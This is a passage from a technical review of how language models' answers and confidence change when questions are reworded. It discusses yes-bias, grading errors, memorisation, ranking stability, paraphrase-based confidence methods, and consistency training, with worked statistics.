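Consistency improved in five of the six cases. The exception was Mistral in mathematics, where it became less consistent but more accurate. Llama became more consistent in mathematics but less accurate. Llama's gains in consistency are the largest but the least reliable, because the benchmark consists of questions on which the original Llama was unstable, and almost any change to the model would make it stable on some of them. The questions were not selected based on Mistral's or Qwen's answers, so those models' smaller gains in general knowledge are better evidence that the training works.

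### Questions that invite a "yes"

Some rewordings push a model towards one answer. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2026) tests four ways of rewording yes-or-no questions: synonyms, antonyms, phrases that seek agreement, and stronger versions of those phrases. Many models answered "yes" more often when the question sought agreement, as in "*Seinfeld* originally aired on NBC, right?"

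Overall accuracy can hide this bias. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" to 50 questions and "no" to another 50, and a model gets 40 of each correct. If adding "right?" switches 10 answers from "no" to "yes" in each group, the model now gets all 50 of the "yes" questions correct but only 30 of the "no" questions. Its accuracy is still 80%, but it answers "yes" 70 times instead of 50. An evaluator should report the share of "yes" answers for each wording and include equal numbers of questions with each correct answer.

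Antonyms caused particular trouble because they usually reverse the right answer. A consistent model has to reply "yes" to "Is lead denser than aluminium?" and "no" to "Is lead less dense than aluminium?" A program that compared these replies directly would count them as a contradiction, so it has to reverse one before comparing them.

Takayama and colleagues found some of this bias in models that had not yet been trained to be agreeable assistants, so that training is not its only source. In an earlier version of the study, *Analyzing How Question Expressions Change the Answer Tendencies of Large Language Models* (2025), they compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" before and after rewording and found that including a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the effect.

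Models don't always lean towards "yes". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared a neutral choice between two options with several yes-or-no versions, including "do you agree" and "don't you agree". The models it tested leaned towards "no", whether that meant agreement or disagreement. A model could lean towards "no" overall and still say "yes" more often when a question ends in "right?", so both results may be correct. But "do you agree" also invites agreement, so the direction of the bias probably depends on the model and the exact phrase.

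A changed answer to a yes-or-no question can also have several causes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) distinguishes the model's judgement, its preference for the word "yes" or "no", and its preference for whichever option comes first. An evaluator can't tell these apart by reversing a single question. To separate them, the evaluator can print the options in both orders and repeat the test with answers such as "denser" and "less dense" in place of "yes" and "no".

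### Reading a drop on paraphrased questions

If a model scores lower on paraphrases than on the original questions, an evaluator should first check the grading. Karmakar and Chatterjee changed a prompt to ask for written reasoning, and the average accuracy of five models on ARC-Challenge fell from 80% to 14%. Their program read only the first character of each reply, which was now often the start of a word such as "Let" or "First". When they searched the same replies for the final answer, accuracy was 76%. All five models had fallen below the 25% expected from guessing, which strongly suggests a grading fault, since a confused model would normally still score about 25%.

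If the grading is sound and the paraphrases are valid, three explanations remain. The model may have memorised the original question during training, the paraphrase may be harder to understand, or the model may be brittle, meaning that small changes in wording alter its answers for no good reason.

| Explanation | Result on an old public benchmark | Result on questions written after training |
|---|---|---|
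| Memorised wording | The original beats nearly every paraphrase | No drop |
| Harder wording | Scores fall for most models, and people also find the paraphrases harder | A similar drop |
| Brittleness | Answers change in both directions, on different questions for different models | Similar changes |

New questions are the most useful control because the model can't have memorised them. Suppose paraphrasing lowers accuracy by 6 points on an old benchmark and by 2 points on new questions of the same kind. If the paraphrases are equally hard in both sets, memorisation accounts for about 4 of the 6 points. The test needs many questions, because even with 1,000 in each set, the 95% confidence interval around those 4 points would be about ±3.4 points if paraphrasing changed 15% of results.

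Published evidence for memorisation is suggestive at best. Navarro Carranza, in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that two models with about seven billion parameters were less accurate on paraphrased science questions from ARC. This fits memorisation, but also the other two explanations. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, by Lunardi and colleagues, found that more models tended to lose accuracy on older benchmarks, which have had longer to enter training data. But the correlation with release date was only −0.33, and with six benchmarks it would have to be stronger than about −0.8 to be statistically significant.

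The results of Kostić and colleagues suggest that harder wording is part of the explanation. Synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by an average of 7.7 points across 23 models, while changes to sentence structure lowered it by only 1.6. In one of their examples, the right answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". The first phrase is the name of his theory, so a psychology student would also find the new version harder. Changing the sentence structure also breaks an exact match with a memorised question, so the smaller drop suggests that exact matches don't matter much. The evidence is not conclusive, because the answer options stayed nearly the same and a model might recognise them.

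### Rankings hold while scores fall

Lunardi and colleagues compared 34 models' accuracy on the original questions and on 1,000 random mixtures of wordings, each using one wording per question. On MMLU, 28 models did better on the original questions, five did about the same and one did worse. These counts don't show how large the drops were. Each mixture contains thousands of questions, so a model's scores barely vary between mixtures, and even a drop of a fraction of a point from its original score would count.

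The average accuracy on paraphrases was 0.54. On the original questions, it was 0.59 if each benchmark counts equally and 0.55 if each question does. The average drop could therefore be from about one to five percentage points.

The ranking of the models changed very little. Lunardi and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. It was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. With 34 models there are 561 pairs, so a tau of 0.9 would mean about 28 swapped. The models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, and models that far apart are unlikely to swap. We therefore can't infer much from a high tau about which of two models with similar scores is better.

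Kostić and colleagues call rankings brittle, although their results are similar. When they substituted synonyms, tau was 0.98 on MMLU, 0.93 on SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) and 0.89 on AMEGA (clinical reasoning). Changing the sentence structure gave 0.99, 0.87 and 0.87. A tau of 0.87 for 23 models means that about 16 of the 253 pairs of models swapped order. The two teams disagree mainly about how much change in the rankings matters. Someone choosing between strong and weak models can rely on the ranking, but someone choosing between closely ranked models needs to test them on several wordings. GPT-4.1-Nano, for example, fell from 8th to 12th on SQuAD after the synonym swaps.

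### Are stronger models more consistent?

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera et al., 2026) argues that models answer more consistently on tasks they are better at. The researchers tested nine open models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, under 24 combinations of prompt wording, number of worked examples, random noise and temperature. A model counted as robust on an example only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Differences in accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness across models and datasets. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, every model was 95% to 97% accurate and gave the same answer all 24 times on 81% to 94% of examples.

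Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because accuracy limits how often a model's result can change between two wordings of a question. If the model is 97% accurate on each wording, its result can change on at most 6% of questions. At 60% accuracy, it can change on up to 80%.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare their results with a random baseline, in which every answer has the same independent chance of being right. At 97% accuracy, this baseline is right all 24 times on only 48% of examples. But real examples differ in difficulty. A model that is always right on 94% of reviews and answers the other 6% by coin toss would have 97% accuracy and about 94% consistency, close to the best result on IMDB. Beating the baseline is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust on examples that are hard for it.

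They also play down differences between models, some of which were large. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b was only one point more accurate than gpt-oss-20b, but it was consistent on 78% of examples, compared with 56% for the smaller model. The study also offers limited evidence against memorisation, because it reworded the prompt template but not the question itself.

Kostić and colleagues, by contrast, found that the relationship between model size and performance loss varied by benchmark. On MMLU, larger models lost more accuracy when synonyms replaced the original words, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models lost less (correlations of −0.47 and −0.67).

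The MMLU result partly reflects how little the smallest models' accuracy could fall before reaching chance. Llama-3.2-1B was 25.7% accurate before the rewording, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is $\frac14+\frac34k$. If rewording then turns a fraction $r$ of the known answers into guesses, accuracy falls by $\frac34kr$. Dividing this fall by the original accuracy minus 25% gives $r$. The table applies this calculation to three families of models.

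| Model | Original accuracy | Drop with synonyms (points) | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.0% | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8% | 8.1 | 21% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 17% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2% | 8.7 | 19% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B | 77.2% | 8.4 | 16% |
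| Qwen3-235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% |

By this measure, the largest Llama and Qwen models lost less than the smallest, and size made little difference for Gemma. The data therefore don't support the idea that larger models are more fragile on MMLU, but they don't show that larger models are reliably more robust either.

Karmakar and Chatterjee tested ten smaller models, with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters, and found no significant relationship between size and the spread of accuracy across prompts. The correlations ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across five benchmarks. Grading may have distorted some of these results. On SST-2, which has two possible answers, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had a spread of 91.6 points, so its accuracy with at least one prompt must have been below 9%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the grading program probably failed to read most of the model's replies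 with that prompt.

In this dispute, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues relate agreement between answers to accuracy, while Kostić and colleagues relate loss of accuracy to the number of parameters. They could both be right if larger models become more consistent mainly on tasks they have nearly mastered. But a more accurate model is not always more consistent. In *SCORE*, Llama-3.1 70B was 6.6 points more accurate than Llama-3 70B on MMLU-Pro across the prompts, but slightly less consistent (70.8% against 72%). A fairer test of whether a model is unusually consistent would compare it with others of similar accuracy on the same questions, after subtracting the disagreement between repeated runs.

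## Improving confidence and consistency, and checking the gain

Some methods replace a model's confidence with a better estimate and leave its answers unchanged. Others change the answers, through a different prompt or further training. Both can improve one score while harming another, so an evaluator has to check more than the score the developers were trying to raise.

### Agreement across wordings as confidence

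If an evaluator asks a question in ten checked wordings, the share of answers that match the most common one can serve as the confidence. If seven of the ten answers to the *Seinfeld* question are NBC, two are ABC and one is CBS, the final answer is NBC with a confidence of 0.7. Unlike repeated sampling of one wording, this method also detects uncertainty that appears only when the wording changes.

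Suppose half of all wordings give NBC a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.5, for an average of 0.7. Asking one wording many times produces a figure near 0.9 or near 0.5, depending on which wording the evaluator happened to choose. If $p_w$ is the probability of the answer under wording $w$, and the evaluator draws $n$ answers from each of $k$ randomly chosen wordings, the variance of the agreement figure is

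$$\frac{\text{Var}(p_w)}{k}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_w(1-p_w)]}{kn}$$

Adding a new wording shrinks both terms, while repeating an existing one shrinks only the second. With ten answers, the standard deviation in this example is 0.24 if they all come from one wording and 0.14 if each comes from a different wording.

Agreement of 0.7 does not guarantee a 70% chance of being right, so the evaluator still has to compare agreement with accuracy on questions with known answers, and rescale the agreement scores if the two don't match.

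### Paraphrases compared with repeats

Cox and colleagues tested this idea on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They fixed the number of answers per question at six or twelve and varied how many paraphrases those answers came from. To measure uncertainty, they converted the answers to embeddings and summed the variance across dimensions, so answers with similar meanings counted as close together. They describe their results as calibration, but they report AUROC, which measures only ranking. The table gives the AUROC for GPT-3.5.

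| Answers per question | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Six from one wording | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| Six from six wordings | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| Twelve from one wording | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| Twelve from six wordings | 0.864 | 0.720 |

Six answers from six wordings did at least as well as twelve answers from one wording. But the gain depended on the measure of uncertainty. With ordinary entropy, AUROC on Natural Questions stayed at about 0.54 no matter how the researchers spread the answers across wordings.

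Paraphrasing improved AUROC without lowering accuracy. Raising the temperature also improved AUROC, because the extra randomness reveals uncertainty, but it lowered accuracy.

The benefit also depended on how the model had been trained. For the chat version of Llama 2, going from one wording to six raised AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.792 to 0.836, with twelve answers per question. For the base version, which had no training on human feedback, AUROC rose only from 0.875 to 0.881. Cox and colleagues infer that training on human feedback makes models more sensitive to wording.

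Their other evidence for this is weaker. They calculated the share of the variance in answers that came from differences between wordings, and it was higher for the chat model (38% against 34% on TriviaQA, with two wordings). But their formula gives 50% for any question whose answers are all identical, while a model unaffected by wording should score about 17%. A model that repeats itself more often could therefore get a higher share even if wording had no effect on it.

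### Adding neutral context

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, found that paraphrasing made confidence estimates worse. Averaged over 16 models, agreement across paraphrases had a lower AUROC and a higher ECE than agreement across repeats on all six benchmarks. They suggest that some paraphrases changed the question's meaning.

Faulty paraphrases could explain why the two studies' results differ. Cox and colleagues compared several paraphrases with repeats of one randomly chosen paraphrase, so faulty paraphrases could affect both sides of the comparison. Wu and colleagues used repeats of the original prompt instead, so faulty paraphrases could affect only one side. The studies also used different models and measures of agreement.

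Wu and colleagues propose a method that leaves the question as it is and puts a neutral sentence on the same topic before it. For example, they put "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. The model answers the original prompt 30 times and the altered prompts 30 times. Cross-contextual consistency, or C3, is

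$$\text{C3}=1-D(P_{\text{original}},\,P_{\text{altered}})$$

where $D$ is the distance between the two distributions of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares C3 with the two kinds of agreement on four of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Repeats: AUROC, ECE | Paraphrases: AUROC, ECE | C3: AUROC, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.861, 0.142 | 0.841, 0.157 | 0.917, 0.072 |
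| CommonsenseQA | 0.643, 0.224 | 0.634, 0.271 | 0.722, 0.189 |
| SimpleQA | 0.792, 0.393 | 0.773, 0.411 | 0.823, 0.166 |
| MMLU statistics | 0.577, 0.382 | 0.547, 0.406 | 0.597, 0.338 |

C3 had the highest AUROC on all six benchmarks. On SimpleQA, its ECE was less than half that of repeated sampling, but its AUROC was only 0.03 higher. Most of that improvement in calibration therefore probably came from lower confidence overall, because the models got most SimpleQA questions wrong.

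C3 measures how much the answers shift, which is different from how much they agree. If a model answers NBC half the time and ABC half the time in both conditions, C3 should be 1 because the two distributions are identical, even though the model has no settled answer. In practice, two batches of 30 answers differ by chance, and more so when the answers are spread out, so some of C3's success may come from ordinary sampling uncertainty. Comparing two batches of answers to the original prompt would show how much.

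### When every wording gets the same wrong answer

As with repeated sampling, agreement across paraphrases is misleading when a model keeps making the same mistake. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly in every wording, and for each question in another 15%, it gives the same wrong answer in every wording. All of these answers have a confidence of 1, but only 80% of them are right. Rescaling could lower the confidence from 1 to 0.8, but it couldn't identify which answers are wrong.

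Wu and colleagues found a cluster of such stable errors among the MMLU statistics questions, where C3's AUROC was only 0.597. They suggest that models pick up common misconceptions during training. The choice of paraphrases can also cause false agreement, for example if every paraphrase of a yes-or-no question invites a "yes".

### Adjusting confidence with distracting text

Jawad and Caragea's CaliDist method lowers a model's confidence if misleading text easily changes its answer or confidence. They designed it mainly for tasks with a fixed list of possible answers.

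1. Record the model's answer and its confidence $p$.
2. For each other possible answer, add text that favours it, such as "Wikipedia claims the answer is ABC". Another style asks "Do you think the answer could be ABC?", and a third puts the misleading text inside the material the model has to judge.
3. Calculate $\mu$, the average over these prompts of the model's confidence in its new answer, counting zero whenever the answer stayed the same.
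4. Calculate $\delta$, the absolute difference between $p$ and the average confidence with the misleading text.
5. Calculate $\lambda=(1-\mu)/(\delta+10^{-10})$ and rescale it to run from 0 to 10.
6. Multiply $p$ by $1/(1+e^{-\beta(\lambda-\alpha)})$ to get the new confidence.

A set of about 200 examples with known answers supplies the limits for rescaling and the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that give the lowest Brier score.

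Jawad and Caragea illustrate the method with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, leaving out the rescaling. If a model starts with a confidence of 0.9 and keeps both its answer and its confidence, its adjusted confidence is still 0.9. If it nearly always switches to another answer with high confidence ($\mu=0.95$, average confidence 0.95), its adjusted confidence is 0.24. If it mostly keeps its answer ($\mu=0.1$) but its average confidence falls to 0.4, its adjusted confidence is 0.41.

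They tested four small open models on seven datasets, and GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on three of the seven. They report that average ECE fell from 23% to 7%. The table shows results for one of the open models, Qwen3 8B, using the "Wikipedia claims" style. The last column is the Brier score from always reporting the model's overall accuracy, estimated from its scores before the adjustment.

| Dataset | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
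|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSciNLI (scientific sentences) | 0.39 → 0.02 | 0.64 → 0.68 | 0.39 → 0.23 | 0.24 |
| PPDB (paraphrase detection) | 0.39 → 0.06 | 0.54 → 0.64 | 0.40 → 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Yahoo Answers (topics) | 0.29 → 0.04 | 0.61 → 0.71 | 0.29 → 0.18 | 0.21 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.16 → 0.02 | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.17 → 0.12 | 0.14 |

Before the adjustment, Qwen3 8B's confidence was almost always near 100%, so using its overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer would have produced most of the Brier score improvement and nearly all of the ECE improvement. The distracting text did add some information, because AUROC rose by 4 to 10 points, which a constant confidence could not have produced.

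The method did much less for stated confidence on the two commercial models. GPT-4o-mini's average ECE was 0.119 before the adjustment and between 0.109 and 0.122 afterwards, depending on the style of distraction. Gemini 2.0 Flash's went from 0.127 to between 0.123 and 0.130. The large gains on these models required token probabilities.

Jawad and Caragea fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each model, dataset and style of distraction. When they applied values fitted on easier datasets to harder ones, the results were better than with no adjustment. But they don't report fitting them on one style of distraction and testing them on another. They also measured calibration on the original questions, so the results don't show whether the adjusted confidence would stay accurate if someone reworded or attacked a question.

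### Paraphrasing the question before answering

Faghih and colleagues instead tried to improve the answers by asking models to write several paraphrases of a SimpleQA question and then use them as context for a single final answer. The next table shows the percentage of questions that models answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined to answer, first with ordinary prompting and then with self-paraphrasing. The last column shows the score per 100 questions, adding one point for each correct answer and subtracting one for each incorrect answer.

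| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 51.3 → 19.4 | −30.3 → −55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 10.6 → 8.0 | −10.6 → −8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 53.6 → 62.7 | −4.6 → −0.5 |
| Llama-3 8B | 4.0 → 5.8 | 39.2 → 54.0 | 56.7 → 40.2 | −35.2 → −48.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.0 → 2.0 | 3.7 → 10.8 | 95.3 → 87.2 | −2.7 → −8.8 |
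| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 → 1.1 | 2.4 → 21.8 | 97.2 → 77.1 | −1.9 → −20.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 49.0 → 19.7 | −45.6 → −72.3 |

The paper reports that performance improved for six of the seven models, which is true if performance is measured only by the share of all questions answered correctly. But GPT-3.5-turbo declined to answer far less often, so it gave about 3 more right answers and 29 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Of the questions it attempted, the share it got right fell from 18.9% to 15.3%.

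If a right answer scores +1 and a wrong answer scores -1, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o improved. GPT-4o was also the only model whose accuracy fell. It gave 2.5 fewer right answers per 100 questions, but also 6.6 fewer wrong ones.

The prompt may have encouraged guessing because it ended with an instruction to give "a single final answer", although the model was also told to say when it didn't know. Running the same prompt without the request for paraphrases would show whether the extra guesses came from the paraphrases or from the instruction to give a single answer.

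### Training for consistency

A developer can also train a model to give similar answers to different wordings of a question, as *RoParQ* did with multiple-choice questions. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) applies this approach to systems that search for documents and pass them to a language model along with the question. In these systems, rewording the question can change which documents the search finds as well as how the model responds to them.

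The researchers separated these effects by measuring consistency first with a new search for each paraphrase and then with the documents held fixed. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, a language-model judge rated consistency at 77.8% with new searches and 88.5% with fixed documents, so fixing the documents removed about half of the inconsistency.

The Con-RAG training method generates several answers to each of six paraphrases of a question. It rewards each answer for sharing words with answers to the other paraphrases and, when the right answer is known, for accuracy. On TriviaQA, training raised judged consistency from 77.8% to 91.3%. Exact-match accuracy rose from 56% to 77%, but the share of replies that contained the right answer somewhere rose only from 74% to 83%. More than half of the exact-match gain therefore probably came from answers having fewer extra words.

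Rewarding both properties worked better than rewarding either alone. The next table gives results for the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B on TriviaQA.

| Reward | Replies containing the right answer | Judged consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency only | 59.0% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy only | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| Both | 68.0% | 81.8% |

If a model is rewarded only for consistency, it can earn the maximum by giving the same reply to everything. The researchers had no accuracy reward for questions with long answers, so they added a penalty for moving too far from the original model. On ELI5, a set of questions that call for explanations, judged consistency rose from 62.8% to 72.7% and judged accuracy from 74% to 78%. On Natural Questions, consistency rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, while accuracy went from 61% to 59%. The training did not noticeably reduce accuracy, but the accuracy figures are whole percentages and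 may come from a test of only 100 questions, which would be too few to rule out a loss of several points.

Ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers can increase the word overlap between a model's answers while making them less accurate and less consistent. On Natural Questions, word overlap rose from 14.2% to 37.1%, but judged accuracy fell from 61% to 22% and judged consistency fell from 53.2% to 36.2%.

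### Checks on a repair

An evaluator should run these checks on the same questions before and after the repair.

| Check | What to measure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh perturbations | Consistency and calibration on rewordings the developers did not use | The repair works only on familiar rewordings |
| Accuracy | Right answers in the original wording and in every wording | The model repeats wrong answers more reliably |
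| Abstentions | Right, wrong and declined answers as separate figures | The model guesses more, or declines almost everything |
| Quality of confidence | AUROC, and the Brier score compared with that of a constant | Confidence has only moved towards average accuracy |
| Real changes of meaning | Right answers after an edit that changes the correct answer | The model ignores details that matter |

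Evaluators should test the repaired model on new perturbations that come from a different source and include kinds of change not used in the repair. If the developers trained a model on paraphrases by one language model, an evaluator could test it on typing errors, new prompt formats and paraphrases by people. Testing a defence against attacks also requires a new search for attacks that work on the repaired model, because even if one rewording no longer works, a similar one may.

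The accuracy check needs enough questions to detect a loss that would matter. If a repair changes whether the answer is right on 10% of questions, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy is about ±6 points with 100 questions and ±2 points with 1,000.

An evaluator can test sensitivity to meaning by pairing each question with a similar one that has a different answer, such as 24 = 2p with 24 = 3p. Paraphrases that failed the meaning check are a good source of such pairs once someone has worked out their correct answers.

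A pair should count as a success only if both answers are right, because counting every changed answer would reward a model that answers at random. Suppose a repair raises the share of questions answered the same way in every wording from 80% to 95%, but lowers the share of successful pairs from 60% to 45%. The model has become more consistent partly by giving the same answer to questions that differ in meaning. A model that answers "NBC" to every question would be perfectly consistent but fail every pair.
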